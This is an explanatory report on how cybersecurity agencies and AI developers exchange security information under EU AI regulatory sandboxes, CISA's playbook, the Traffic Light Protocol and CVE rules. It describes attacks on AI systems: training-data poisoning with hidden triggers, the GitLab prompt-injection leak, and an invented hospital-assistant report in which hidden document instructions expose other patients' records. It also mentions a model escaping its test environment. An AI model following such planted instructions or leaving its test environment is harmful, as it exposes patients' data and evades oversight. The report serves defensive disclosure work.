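# Information sharing between cybersecurity agencies and AI developers in regulatory sandboxes

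## Regulatory sandboxes, cybersecurity agencies and AI developers

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a company develops and tests a product under the supervision of a public authority, following a plan they have both agreed. Financial regulators ran the first sandboxes, and governments now run them for artificial intelligence (AI) too. During the tests, an AI developer (any organisation that builds an AI model or system) may learn things that matter well beyond its own product. For example, it may find that its model can break into a common type of server, or that outsiders can trick the model into handing over other users' data. Cybersecurity agencies, the public bodies responsible for cyber defence, want to hear about such findings early. They also know a good deal about current attacks that a developer cannot see for itself. The two sides can exchange this information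 in a sandbox, but they also have other channels, since some laws require companies to report security problems and some companies share them by choice.

### What a regulatory sandbox is

Regulatory sandboxes began in British financial regulation in the 2010s. Ciarravano and Seferi, in *Cybersecurity Of and Through Regulatory Sandboxes*, credit the Financial Conduct Authority with pioneering them in 2015, while Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, puts the start in 2016. Firms were launching financial services that the existing rules were not written for. A sandbox let a firm try such a service on a small scale, with the regulator watching, before either side knew exactly how the rules applied. Regulators in energy, transport, telecommunications and health also adopted sandboxes, and Britain and Norway had sandboxes for AI products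 before the EU legislated on them.

Most of these programmes have a legal basis, limits on time and scope, a testing plan that the firm and regulator work out together, and safeguards for the public that stay in force throughout. They differ in whether they relax legal requirements. Singapore's financial regulator may relax certain requirements during a test, whereas the European Blockchain Sandbox gives participants legal advice but no exemptions, as Ciarravano and Seferi point out. Admission to a sandbox therefore doesn't guarantee immunity, and a developer has to check the terms of the particular programme.

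The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every Member State to set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox or join an existing one. In a sandbox, as the Act defines it, a company develops, trains, validates or tests an innovative AI system "pursuant to a sandbox plan for a limited time under ...". Spain moved first, opening its sandbox in 2025 with 12 systems of the kind the Act classes as high-risk. That August, the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern could find no other AI sandbox operating in the 27 Member States.

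Programmers used the word "sandbox" long before regulators borrowed it. To them it means an isolated computer system for running software without danger to the main system, and "test environment" is a clearer name for it. When a newspaper reports that an AI model has escaped from its sandbox, it means a test environment, and no regulator may have been involved. Criminals build test environments too. In one case from June 2026, attackers used several AI agents to try out malicious code against different security products and report on what got past them.

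A company in a regulatory sandbox may well also run its model in a test environment, although the AI Act allows tests in real-world conditions too. Ciarravano and Seferi distinguish the cybersecurity *of* a sandbox, which means protecting its data and equipment, from cybersecurity *through* a sandbox, which means using the programme to check whether a product meets security requirements. Both can produce information relevant to a cybersecurity agency. A breach of the sandbox may expose every participant's secrets, and a failed security check may reveal a weakness that other companies' products share.

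### The four parties and what each wants

AI developers want to know whether their products will comply with the law before they spend too much money on them. They would also like the authorities to tell them about attacks on similar products. But any flaw they disclose could help a competitor, an official building a case against them, or an attacker if the information leaks before the flaw is fixed.

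Under the AI Act, the competent authority runs the sandbox. It gives guidance, supervises the tests, and hopes to learn enough about new products to apply the rules sensibly. This authority is often an AI or digital regulator with no particular role in cyber defence. Resources may also differ between countries, and Marcelin raises the possibility that companies will choose the least strict sandbox.

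Cybersecurity agencies are responsible for cyber defence. They include ENISA for the EU as a whole, CISA in the United States and the NCSC in Britain. Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) work alongside or inside these agencies, receiving reports of security problems and helping to deal with them. They are mainly concerned with who else a problem could affect. If one company's product contains a faulty component, the CSIRT wants to know immediately which hospitals and power stations use the same component. It has little use for information about whether the company broke a rule on AI documentation.

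That question does interest the market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale and can order corrections or impose penalties. The European Commission's AI Office has comparable powers over the most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU. *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026) lists these powers as fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and, in extreme cases, withdrawal of a model from the EU market.

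A CSIRT would thus treat a developer's frank account of a flaw as a warning, but a market surveillance authority could use it as evidence. The difficulty is greatest where the same body both helps developers and enforces the rules. According to Ciarravano and Seferi, the market surveillance authority usually supervises sandboxes for a single industry. The official who helps a developer test its product may then work at the same authority as the official who can fine the developer.

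### Vulnerabilities, incidents and disclosure

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a clinic's booking website shows each patient a page with a number in its address, and anyone who changes the number sees another patient's records. The site has this vulnerability from the day it opens, even if nobody ever notices. An incident is an event that has compromised a system or caused harm, such as somebody running through the numbers and copying ten thousand records.

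Some incidents do not involve a software flaw. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used passwords stolen in earlier break-ins to compromise several devices that did not require two-factor authentication.

If an honest visitor spots the flaw first, they can use coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The visitor privately tells the maker of the booking software, and the two agree on a period, perhaps 90 days, for the maker to fix it. The visitor publishes the details once the fix is available or the time has run out. A CSIRT can act as a go-between, which helps when the maker does not answer or several makers use the same code. Many such flaws are listed in a public catalogue under an identifier called a CVE number.

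### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

This procedure works well as long as nobody else finds the flaw while the maker is repairing it, and users install the repair before attackers can use the published details. AI has made both conditions harder to meet. In its July 2026 note, ENISA described how the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from years to months and now, potentially, to hours or even minutes. The Dutch cybersecurity agency similarly told the public that a defender who finds a flaw in private can no longer count on a head start.

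ENISA cited industry research showing that attackers can, in the fastest case, turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within 15 minutes. Even an attacker who needed a month would often find systems still unpatched. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 45% of the IT service providers in a survey had taken more than three months to patch critical systems, a figure from ENISA's November report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union. A patch can also help attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old version of a program with the new one and see what the maker changed.

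The number of flaws is also a problem. One organisation told ENISA that it had logged about 80 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began to use tools built on the most advanced AI models, the count rose to about 500 a day. These figures come from a single unnamed organisation and are not an average, but the trend matches what happened elsewhere. By early 2026, AI-written reports were overwhelming the volunteers who maintain free software. According to ENISA, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their disclosure programme in January 2026 because they could not keep up with the volume and noise.

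Companies have told ENISA that the quality of AI-generated reports rose markedly over the following months. Reviewers now have fewer false reports to dismiss, but each valid one requires a repair. Checking and repairing flaws has replaced finding them as the slow and expensive part of the work. Reviewers can't safely ignore minor flaws either, because the latest models can combine several weaknesses, each fairly harmless alone, into a working attack.

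It is harder to establish how much of this shows up in actual attacks. The *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026) found that exploiting vulnerabilities accounted for 60.4% of unauthorised access, and that criminals, state-linked groups and propaganda operations were all using AI. But its data cover 2025, so they predate the models that caused the alarm. They show that software flaws were already a main way in before AI made them easy to find. For 2026, ENISA's November report rated the threat to the EU as "substantial". That rating means serious disruption to essential services and EU institutions is a realistic possibility, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). ENISA's report also credited most Member States with mature or advanced defences.

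The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reached a similar view. The main finding of its November technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), is that AI magnifies the reach and impact of familiar attacks, and that AI agents have begun to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. The test environment for malicious code and the stolen passwords are both among GAO's few examples, which rely on industry reporting. In the password case, the attacker used several commercial AI services to apply existing methods at scale, and better basic security would have prevented the attack.

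GAO found that generative AI can also help defenders detect vulnerabilities in source code and sift large amounts of network data quickly. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* predicts that attackers will benefit first, because AI reduces the time, skill and effort that an attack requires, but that security could become stronger in the long run if governments and companies invest and coordinate.

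AI developers can therefore have security information that few software companies have had before. A developer that tests a new model's ability to attack computers learns, before the public does, what attackers may soon be able to do. If the model finds flaws in other companies' software, the developer knows about them before they are fixed. When attackers rent commercial AI services, as in GAO's password case, the company that runs the service may have records of their requests. Cybersecurity agencies have no other ready source for much of this information.

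AI systems also have their own weaknesses. In a separate paper on the misuse of generative AI, GAO observed that attackers and researchers keep finding new ways to manipulate it, so developers have to keep looking for vulnerabilities and addressing them. The booking website's maker can remove its flaw by adding a check on who is asking for the page. But if the clinic replaces the site with an AI assistant, and a patient finds a wording that makes the assistant reveal someone else's records, the developer can train the model to refuse or filter such requests, but another wording may still work.

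Official bodies in the US and the EU have concluded that too little information is being shared. Several of GAO's experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and GAO included better sharing of threat information among 16 policy options, which it did not present as recommendations. In September, the EU's Court of Auditors complained that gaps in information sharing hamper the response to major cyber incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident Response*). However, more reports will not help by themselves, and a scheme that only adds to their number could make things worse. ENISA has acknowledged that it and the national CSIRTs may need more capacity to cope with a large wave of new vulnerabilities, and it fears that simultaneous incidents could overwhelm national authorities.

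### Three routes for the same information

If the developer of the clinic's AI assistant discovers the trick with the form of words while the assistant is still in a regulatory sandbox, the developer can tell the competent authority as part of the project. The sandbox plan and the law behind it determine what happens next, including whether a cybersecurity agency is told. Only companies admitted to a sandbox can use this route, and only while their project lasts.

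Developers have less choice about sharing information when the law requires them to report, because it determines which events they must report, to whom and how fast. In the EU, the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (which covers the security of products with digital elements) and NIS2 (the directive on the security of important organisations and services) all impose such duties, but different events trigger them. A developer may not have to report a weakness under any of these laws if nobody has exploited it. If someone uses that weakness to steal patients' records, both the developer and the clinic may have to report the theft, possibly to different authorities.

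Where no law compels disclosure, the developer may still tell a CSIRT or share the finding through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where organisations with a common security interest exchange warnings. The parties then agree who may see the information and what they may do with it. ENISA also relies on voluntary sharing. Its study *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape* lists the agency's partnership programme with companies as one source of the incidents analysed, and includes the ISACs for the car industry, aviation and internet domain registries among its contributors.

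## What the two sides have to share, and in what form

The content of security information determines who needs it and how much harm a leak would do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, uses three categories: weaknesses in the most advanced AI models, threats against those models, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks. These categories appear in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from a workshop at the US standards agency. A cybersecurity agency would also want to hear about flaws that a model has found in other companies' software, and about customers who use a model to attack someone.

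The slides separate this continuous exchange from mandatory incident reporting. They also include a warning against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. A developer that mentions a problem to an official before fully understanding it needs to know whether that counts as filing a report.

### From the developer to the agency

Attackers can exploit weaknesses in the AI system itself. They can poison the training data by adding examples that make the finished model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. They can also manipulate the model's inputs. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of changes too small for a person to notice that make a vision model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Or they can steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. The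 developer or an outside researcher usually learns of such a weakness first. Companies that have built products on the model also need to know, and so do rival developers, because the same attack often works on several models. If a report of the weakness leaks before there is a defence, anyone who reads it can try the attack.

Developers seem reluctant to warn each other. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. An agency could pass on the warning without naming the company it came from.

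When an AI model finds flaws in other people's software, its developer may hold details of hundreds of them at once. The software's makers need these details first, then the CSIRT and the users. A leak is especially dangerous because it exposes everyone who runs the software, including people who may never have heard of the AI developer. The agency also needs evidence that the flaws are real. At the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI-enabled discovery, some participants described at least ten times as many reports as before, and several noted that false reports now look as professional as true ones.

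When someone misuses the developer's service, the developer has records of their account details, payments, IP addresses and requests. The agency can use these to find victims and to connect the attack with others it has seen. But the records also contain the conversations of customers, some of whom will turn out to be innocent. A leak would expose those conversations and tell the attackers they are being watched.

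Tests can cause incidents as well as reveal weaknesses. If a model gets out of its test environment and into somebody else's computer, the owner needs to know at once, and the agency needs to find out whether the model reached anyone else. The developer will worry about embarrassment and about exposing details of an unreleased product. Test results can also matter to the agency when there is no incident. Learning that a new model can break into well-defended networks gives defenders time to prepare, but criminals who see the same result will know which model to steal or rent.

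### From the agency to the developer

Agencies hold threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of who is attacking whom, why and by what methods. Its most practical form is the indicator of compromise, a trace left by an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A developer can search its records for these indicators. If an IP address used in a recent attack on a hospital also appears in the developer's customer login records, the developer knows which account to examine. Indicators lose much of their value if they leak, because the attacker can switch to a new address. A leak may also reveal how the agency obtained them.

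Developers also need attack patterns to test against. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and a developer in a regulatory sandbox could work through the relevant ones before release. ATLAS is public and can be shared freely, but an agency may know of newer techniques that it has seen only in confidential investigations. An early warning about an unpatched flaw in a program the developer uses can help the developer protect itself before the flaw becomes public. These warnings are even more sensitive, because each company that receives one could leak the details.

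### CISA's playbook

The most detailed official attempt to organise this exchange for AI is the playbook that CISA published in January 2025. It came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. It followed two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted the first in Northern Virginia in June 2024, and Scale AI hosted the second in San Francisco that autumn, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*. The second exercise simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector.

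CISA wanted to see how companies would handle a multi-stage AI incident and what the two sides could usefully tell each other. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the second group also tried out a draft of the playbook. CISA credited about 150 specialists from government, industry and international partners with shaping the finished version. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. An executive at Cisco, which also contributed, told Axios that the exercises had let companies look officials "in the eye" and judge how those officials would use the information.

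CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist with nine headings, though CISA accepts incomplete submissions. Much of the checklist applies to any cyberattack: how the company detected the problem, which addresses and files the attacker used, how far the attacker got, who the victims are and what the company has done so far. The sender also states whether the information is first-hand and how confident they are in it. The AI-specific questions cover the model's name, version, architecture, source and stage of development, the platforms it is connected to, and the outside systems it could reach directly. CISA also asks for the prompt that caused the failure and the model's response.

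JCDC partners can email the checklist, while CISA's web form provides an encrypted channel. CISA asks companies to use its vulnerability reporting page for working demonstrations of an attack that are not yet public. Its staff combine a submission with existing information, check and analyse it, remove identifying details and add context. They may then notify victims, publish a warning, share ways of detecting the attack or help disrupt the attacker's servers. They may also pass the information to companies, other US authorities and foreign partners, within the limits the sender has set.

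CISA left fairness, ethics and AI safety out of the playbook's scope, defining AI safety as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. Companies are supposed to handle these issues through their own procedures. The playbook imposes no duties, and the legal protection CISA described for those who share covers only certain technical information.

Companies may no longer be able to rely on every detail of the playbook. CISA promised regular updates, but the January 2025 text appears to be the only edition. The press release now carries a banner saying that archived material may not reflect current policy, though this does not withdraw the playbook. The programme's future was uncertain when the playbook was published, because CISA's director was leaving within days and Axios reported that Republican Senate leaders wanted to abolish the agency. CISA still exists, and one of its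 officials spoke at the CVE Program's forum in July 2026. A developer can still use the checklist to write a good report, but should ask CISA who will handle it.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

The limits that a sender sets usually take the form of a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard, and version 2.0 has been current since August 2022, according to INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity agency. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels:

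- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. If someone reveals the information in a meeting, it stays with the people in the room.
- TLP:AMBER allows recipients to tell colleagues and clients who need to know in order to protect themselves. The stricter form, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows recipients to tell their wider community, which means the cybersecurity community unless the sender defines it otherwise. They may not post the information publicly.
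- TLP:CLEAR places no limit on sharing.

A recipient who wants to share the information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The sender can also add conditions. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's CSIRT, uses an extra tag that forbids recipients to reveal the source. Its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* explains that the tag is useful when the person reporting a vulnerability wants to stay anonymous.

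The difference between the two forms of AMBER matters a great deal when the recipient is a national CSIRT. Its "clients" include all the organisations it serves, so it can warn every hospital that needs the information under TLP:AMBER, but none of them under TLP:AMBER+STRICT. A cautious developer that picks the stricter label may therefore prevent the CSIRT from issuing the warnings the developer wanted.

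The labels also offer limited protection. FIRST says they are not a formal classification scheme and are not intended to affect freedom of information laws. TLP:AMBER+STRICT keeps information inside an organisation, but if that organisation both runs a regulatory sandbox and enforces the rules, the label does not exclude its enforcement staff. The label permits sharing only for protection against further harm, but the law determines whether enforcement staff may use the information as evidence.

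### CVE identifiers

Everyone a label allows to hear about a flaw can refer to it by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so they know they are discussing the same one. More than 530 organisations can issue these identifiers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), and many of them are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. Each identifier has a public record that names at least one affected product and the type of flaw. A hospital's IT department can compare these records with a list of the software it runs, but it can't tell from the records alone which flaw to fix first.

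The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An issuing organisation should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and must not refuse one solely because the product uses AI. If it cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign one.

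Two other rules limit the use of CVE identifiers in regulatory sandboxes. Issuers should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that have never been publicly available, which rules out many products that companies bring to a sandbox. They must also reject an identifier if nobody publishes the flaw. A finding that stays confidential between a developer and an authority will therefore never appear in the catalogue, even if other companies are about to make the same mistake.

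AI developers can use the system more easily for flaws that their models find in released software. The CVE Program has designed a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, in which leading AI companies issue identifiers themselves. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a human check each finding, and notify the software's maker before publishing serious flaws. They should also propose a fix where feasible. If the maker does not issue identifiers itself, the AI company may assign one and publish the record after 72 hours, unless another issuer has already done so. This wait is much shorter than the 90 days common in coordinated disclosure, and an overworked volunteer maintainer could easily miss the deadline.

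### Why AI weaknesses fit these formats badly

Some practitioners doubt that AI needs its own formats. In *Thoughts*, a commentary on the CISA exercises, Lucas argued that AI is simply a technique, and that the fields adopting it already have processes and sharing structures robust enough to adapt. Some cases support him. GitLab, a code-hosting platform, had a flaw that let an attacker extract the contents of a private discussion by prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an AI system will read). The entry in GCVE's *CWE 1427* looks like any other CVE record, listing the affected versions, beginning with 16.0, and the releases in which GitLab fixed the problem, such as 17.8.2. The type of weakness also has a standard name, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting".

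The record works because GitLab could fix the flaw in its own software. A record for the underlying model is harder to write. A conventional program usually responds the same way to the same input, whereas a malicious instruction to a language model may fail nine times and work the tenth. As with the clinic's AI assistant, there may be no patch that removes the failure. CVE issuers are also told that, in most cases, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defence does not count as a vulnerability, and an issuer could reasonably apply this to a new wording that gets past a filter.

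NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, argues that the identifiers belong to the applications around a model and almost never to the model. Any model can be manipulated by someone with unrestricted access to it, so a record for each one would only repeat what is already known. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for models with deliberately poisoned training data, because users can identify and replace the affected file. The company has an interest in keeping its models out of a catalogue of flaws, but the CVE Program's own working group on AI also told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications. The argument is convincing for repairs, because the maker of the application can often limit the damage. However, identifying only the applications is less helpful to a CSIRT that wants to know which other products use a model with an unusually bad weakness.

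Anthropic offers Claude in several model families, versions and modes, and customers reach it through a website, an API or other companies' products. A trick may work in only some of these combinations. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it, yet most of the 12 reporting systems had a standard field only for the model's name. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two included a question about whether the sender had already made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first.

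The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and a reporter can send the completed form to several developers and agencies at once. It is too early to know whether it brings in more or better reports. Some companies could not receive one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities.

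### A report on a hospital triage assistant

Suppose a company is using a regulatory sandbox to test an AI assistant for hospitals. The assistant reads documents that patients upload, looks up their records and suggests how urgently each patient should see a doctor. The company's testers discover that instructions hidden in a document can make the assistant include other patients' records in its summary. The company's report to the national CSIRT, shown below, uses the nine headings of CISA's checklist and adds three: the label, the success rate and the disclosure status. The company, the product and all the figures are invented.

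| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | TLP:AMBER. The CSIRT may warn hospitals that need to know. |
| Description | A vulnerability, confirmed first-hand. Hidden text in an uploaded document can make the assistant reveal other patients' records. No known incident. |
| First detection | The developer's testers, 3 November 2026, during planned security tests. |
| System and network vulnerabilities | No known exploitation, no public demonstration and no CVE identifier. |
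| Affected AI system | Triage assistant 2.3, not yet on sale. It runs on another company's general-purpose model, June 2026 version. Attack route: the patient upload page. The assistant can search all patient records. |
| Success rate | 14 of 200 attempts. With an added filter, 2 of 400. |
| Affected users | None so far, as the test records were fictional. After release, every patient of a hospital using the product. |
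| Broader impacts | An attacker needs only a patient account. Other products that use the same model to read outside documents may have the same weakness. The developer has not tested them. |
| Mitigations | Filter in place since 5 November. By 20 November, the assistant will be able to open only the record of the patient it is assessing. |
| Attribution | No known attacker. Technique: prompt injection through a document. |
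| Technical data | Test document and outputs available through the CSIRT's encrypted channel, under TLP:RED. |
| Disclosure status | Model supplier informed on 4 November. Nothing published. The developer proposes to agree a date with the supplier and the CSIRT. |

The developer can't simply write "fixed" after adding the filter, because hidden instructions can still work. Before the filter, they worked 7% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker who uploaded ten documents would have had a 52% chance. The filter reduces *p* to about 0.5%, but an attacker who uploads a hundred documents still has a 39% chance, and a newly worded instruction might succeed more often.

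Restricting the assistant to one patient's record is a much stronger remedy. The model may still follow a hidden instruction, but it can no longer open any other patient's record. NVIDIA has this kind of fix in mind, and the developer can make it without the model supplier's help.

A hidden instruction could also make the assistant rate a patient with chest pain as a routine case. CISA excluded risks to health from its playbook, so a developer that followed the checklist might leave out the most dangerous consequence of the flaw. The developer would have to raise it separately with the hospital and the competent authority. Because the assistant has never been on sale, the flaw should not receive a CVE identifier. The CSIRT would have to describe the problem in words and tell hospitals to check any assistant that reads documents from outside and can open more than one patient's record.

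## How an EU AI regulatory sandbox handles security information, from application to exit report

When the triage assistant's developer finds the flaw, a competent authority is already supervising the project. Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act govern how such a project runs. The EU amended both in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements*. The amended wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). On 10 November, the Commission added detailed rules in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487.

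Europalov's *KI-forordningen*, a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reproduces the regulation's 26 recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which the Commission explains its rules. An earlier draft of the regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), went out for comment in December 2025. The draft's ten articles show how officials planned each step, but they are not law. The Commission had changed several points by November, so a developer should check any detail from the draft against the final articles.

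Few companies can use the procedure yet. Member States originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a regulatory sandbox running, but the Omnibus extended the deadline to 2 August 2027. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) repeats a European Parliament count of states' progress by August 2025. Spain had a sandbox, five other states were building one, four had declared an intention to and sixteen had communicated no plans. States can also meet the duty through a joint sandbox, and the Commission encourages them to run pilots before they formally designate a competent authority.

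The table below lists the documents a project can produce. The rows for the written proof and exit report are based on the Act, and the others on the December 2025 draft. Notified bodies are organisations that check certain products before they go on sale.

| Document | Security information it may contain | Who receives it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The system's design, connections and known weaknesses | Competent authority | No rule |
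| Sandbox plan | Safeguards, test methods, incident procedure | Developer and competent authority | No general publication |
| Authority's records | Test results, vulnerabilities, repairs | Competent authority; market surveillance authority on request | Only tools such as tests and benchmarks |
| Notice of suspension | Reasons for stopping | AI Office | No rule |
| Written proof | Activities completed successfully | Developer, who can show it to notified bodies and market surveillance authorities | Possible, not required |
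| Exit report | Activities, results and lessons | As for the written proof; Commission and AI Board if the developer agrees | Only if developer and authority both agree |
| Annual report | Results from all the authority's projects | AI Office and AI Board | Yes |

The column of recipients includes no CSIRT. A finding reaches a CSIRT only if a cybersecurity agency takes part in the project, another law requires a report, or somebody decides to pass it on.

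### Application and selection

Under the draft, a company applies with a form about itself and its project. The AI system must either not be on sale yet or be due for a substantial modification. The authority considers whether the company needs a sandbox, what regulators could learn, the public benefit, how innovative the system is, and how mature and economically viable the proposal is. It has three months to decide. Small companies have priority and normally pay nothing.

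In the final recitals, the Commission asks authorities to concentrate on cases of legal uncertainty, so a developer that only wants someone to look for security holes is a weak candidate. The triage developer has a better case because it is unclear whether its filter, which still lets through an occasional hidden instruction, would satisfy the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in Article 15 of the Act. The final recitals also include improved safety and new methods of compliance as forms of innovation, whereas the draft mentioned only new technology and new applications. A company could now seek admission on the basis of a new defence against prompt injection.

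The draft had no rule on deleting a company's information if the authority rejected its application, although the Act's general confidentiality duties apply. A cautious developer can use the application form to name the type of weakness and leave out the working attack.

If the developer already knows of a flaw that other products may share, it should tell a CSIRT while the application is pending rather than wait for the sandbox to start. A three-month wait would be about as long as the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw.

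The draft also let a company apply jointly with deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) or other relevant third parties. The triage developer could apply with a hospital, and perhaps with the supplier of the underlying model. Both would then take part from the start, and the hospital's security staff could raise problems with their own CSIRT.

### The sandbox plan

After selection, the company and the competent authority agree on a sandbox plan. Article 57 requires appropriate safeguards, and since the Omnibus, the sandbox plan must include any plan for testing in real-world conditions. Under the draft, the plan had to cover at least the system, the timetable, the aims, the legal requirements under examination and the safeguards.

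The plan also had to state whether the project would process personal data and whether the data protection authority needed to join. The draft had no matching item for cybersecurity, so an official could work through the whole list without considering whether to involve the CSIRT.

The draft required a procedure for monitoring, managing and reporting serious incidents only "when considered necessary and appropriate" in view of the likely risks. A system that sorts holiday photographs might not need one, but the triage assistant could not reasonably go without one once it dealt with real patients, because a wrong rating can delay treatment for a heart attack.

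Authorities now have less freedom to write their own plans. Under the draft, they were to take account of templates from the AI Board, where the Member States coordinate their work on the Act. Under the final recitals, they should apply the available templates and depart from them only where strictly necessary and with good reason. If the Board's template has no line for a CSIRT contact, few national plans are likely to include one. Adding that line to the template would be the simplest way to fix the omission across the EU.

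The developer also has to identify confidential material in the plan as well as it can. Under the draft's article on exit reports, the authority was to presume that it could disclose any information the plan didn't identify as confidential. But a developer writes the plan before the tests begin, so it can't list a vulnerability that nobody has found. The draft allowed updates to the plan only if both sides agreed. The final recitals require authorities to respect confidentiality but don't mention the presumption. A developer should therefore find out whether the final version kept the presumption, and describe confidential material by category in any case.

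A plan for the triage assistant could deal with most of these problems by agreement. For example, it might provide that:

- the developer tells the national CSIRT within 24 hours of confirming a vulnerability that other products may share;
- unrepaired vulnerabilities, test documents and their outputs are confidential from the moment of discovery;
- tests with real patients stop if the assistant opens a record it has no reason to open;
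- the exit report gives the success rate of an attack before and after each repair.

The sandbox rules do not demand these clauses, so the developer or the authority has to propose them.

### When a cybersecurity agency takes part

Article 57(10) requires the competent authority to involve other authorities to the extent that a system processes personal data or otherwise falls "under the supervisory remit" of those authorities. They then help supervise the aspects within their powers. The article names data protection authorities but not cybersecurity agencies, so a cybersecurity agency has to show that it supervises some aspect of the system.

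Many agencies would struggle to do so, because CSIRTs don't usually supervise products. An agency has a much stronger claim if it also enforces the Cyber Resilience Act and the project involves a product the Act covers. NIS2 provides a weaker argument, because an agency that checks a hospital's security under NIS2 supervises the hospital, not the company that writes its software. But once the hospital connects the triage assistant to its own network for a real-world test, the agency can reasonably argue that the project falls at least partly within its remit.

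The draft's recitals mentioned only data protection authorities. In recital 11 of the final regulation, the Commission added that other authorities should take part "as appropriate" when a project examines issues within their remit. Its examples are the authorities that protect fundamental rights and those that provide access to data. Cybersecurity agencies are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive.

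Where Article 57(10) applies, "as appropriate" does not allow the competent authority to leave an agency out, because the Commission cannot override the Act in an implementing regulation, let alone in a recital. The phrase does give the authority some choice over how to involve the agency. The Act does not define what it means for an authority to be "associated" with a sandbox, so an agency's involvement could range from attending every meeting to answering a single question by email.

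It is unclear who prompted the broader wording. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and may run a regulatory sandbox for them, sent formal comments on the draft on 6 March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). The Omnibus then required the Commission's rules to cover governance, including the involvement of data protection authorities and cooperation at national and EU level, as a comparison of the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* shows. The Commission therefore had a new legal duty to address cooperation, regardless of the comments.

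A competent authority can also invite an agency that has no legal right to take part. The final recitals encourage authorities to involve research laboratories, standards organisations and other relevant bodies where appropriate. For a small AI regulator with no security specialists, inviting an outside body may be the most practical way to check whether a repair works.

The national examples so far do not establish a model for this. In Germany, three bodies ran a pilot: the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as telecommunications and energy, the federal data protection commissioner, and Hesse's digital ministry. The Hessian Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation (2026) published the final report in March. The federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, was not an organiser, though an agency can still advise without being one. This choice of organisers follows the Act's emphasis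 on data protection.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, runs the country's regulatory sandbox. According to Marcelin, it used its early experience to publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the Act. Guidelines can pass on security lessons to developers who never took part, but they take too long to write to warn developers about a flaw that hasn't been fixed yet.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Member States updated each other on their regulatory sandbox work at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. Its short account gives no details about security findings or the role of CSIRTs.

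### Supervised testing

Under the draft, the competent authority keeps a secure record of the activities and the AI systems involved, and can ask for further information when it needs it. The authority would record the triage testers' finding of 3 November as the result of a planned test, and could also ask for the test document.

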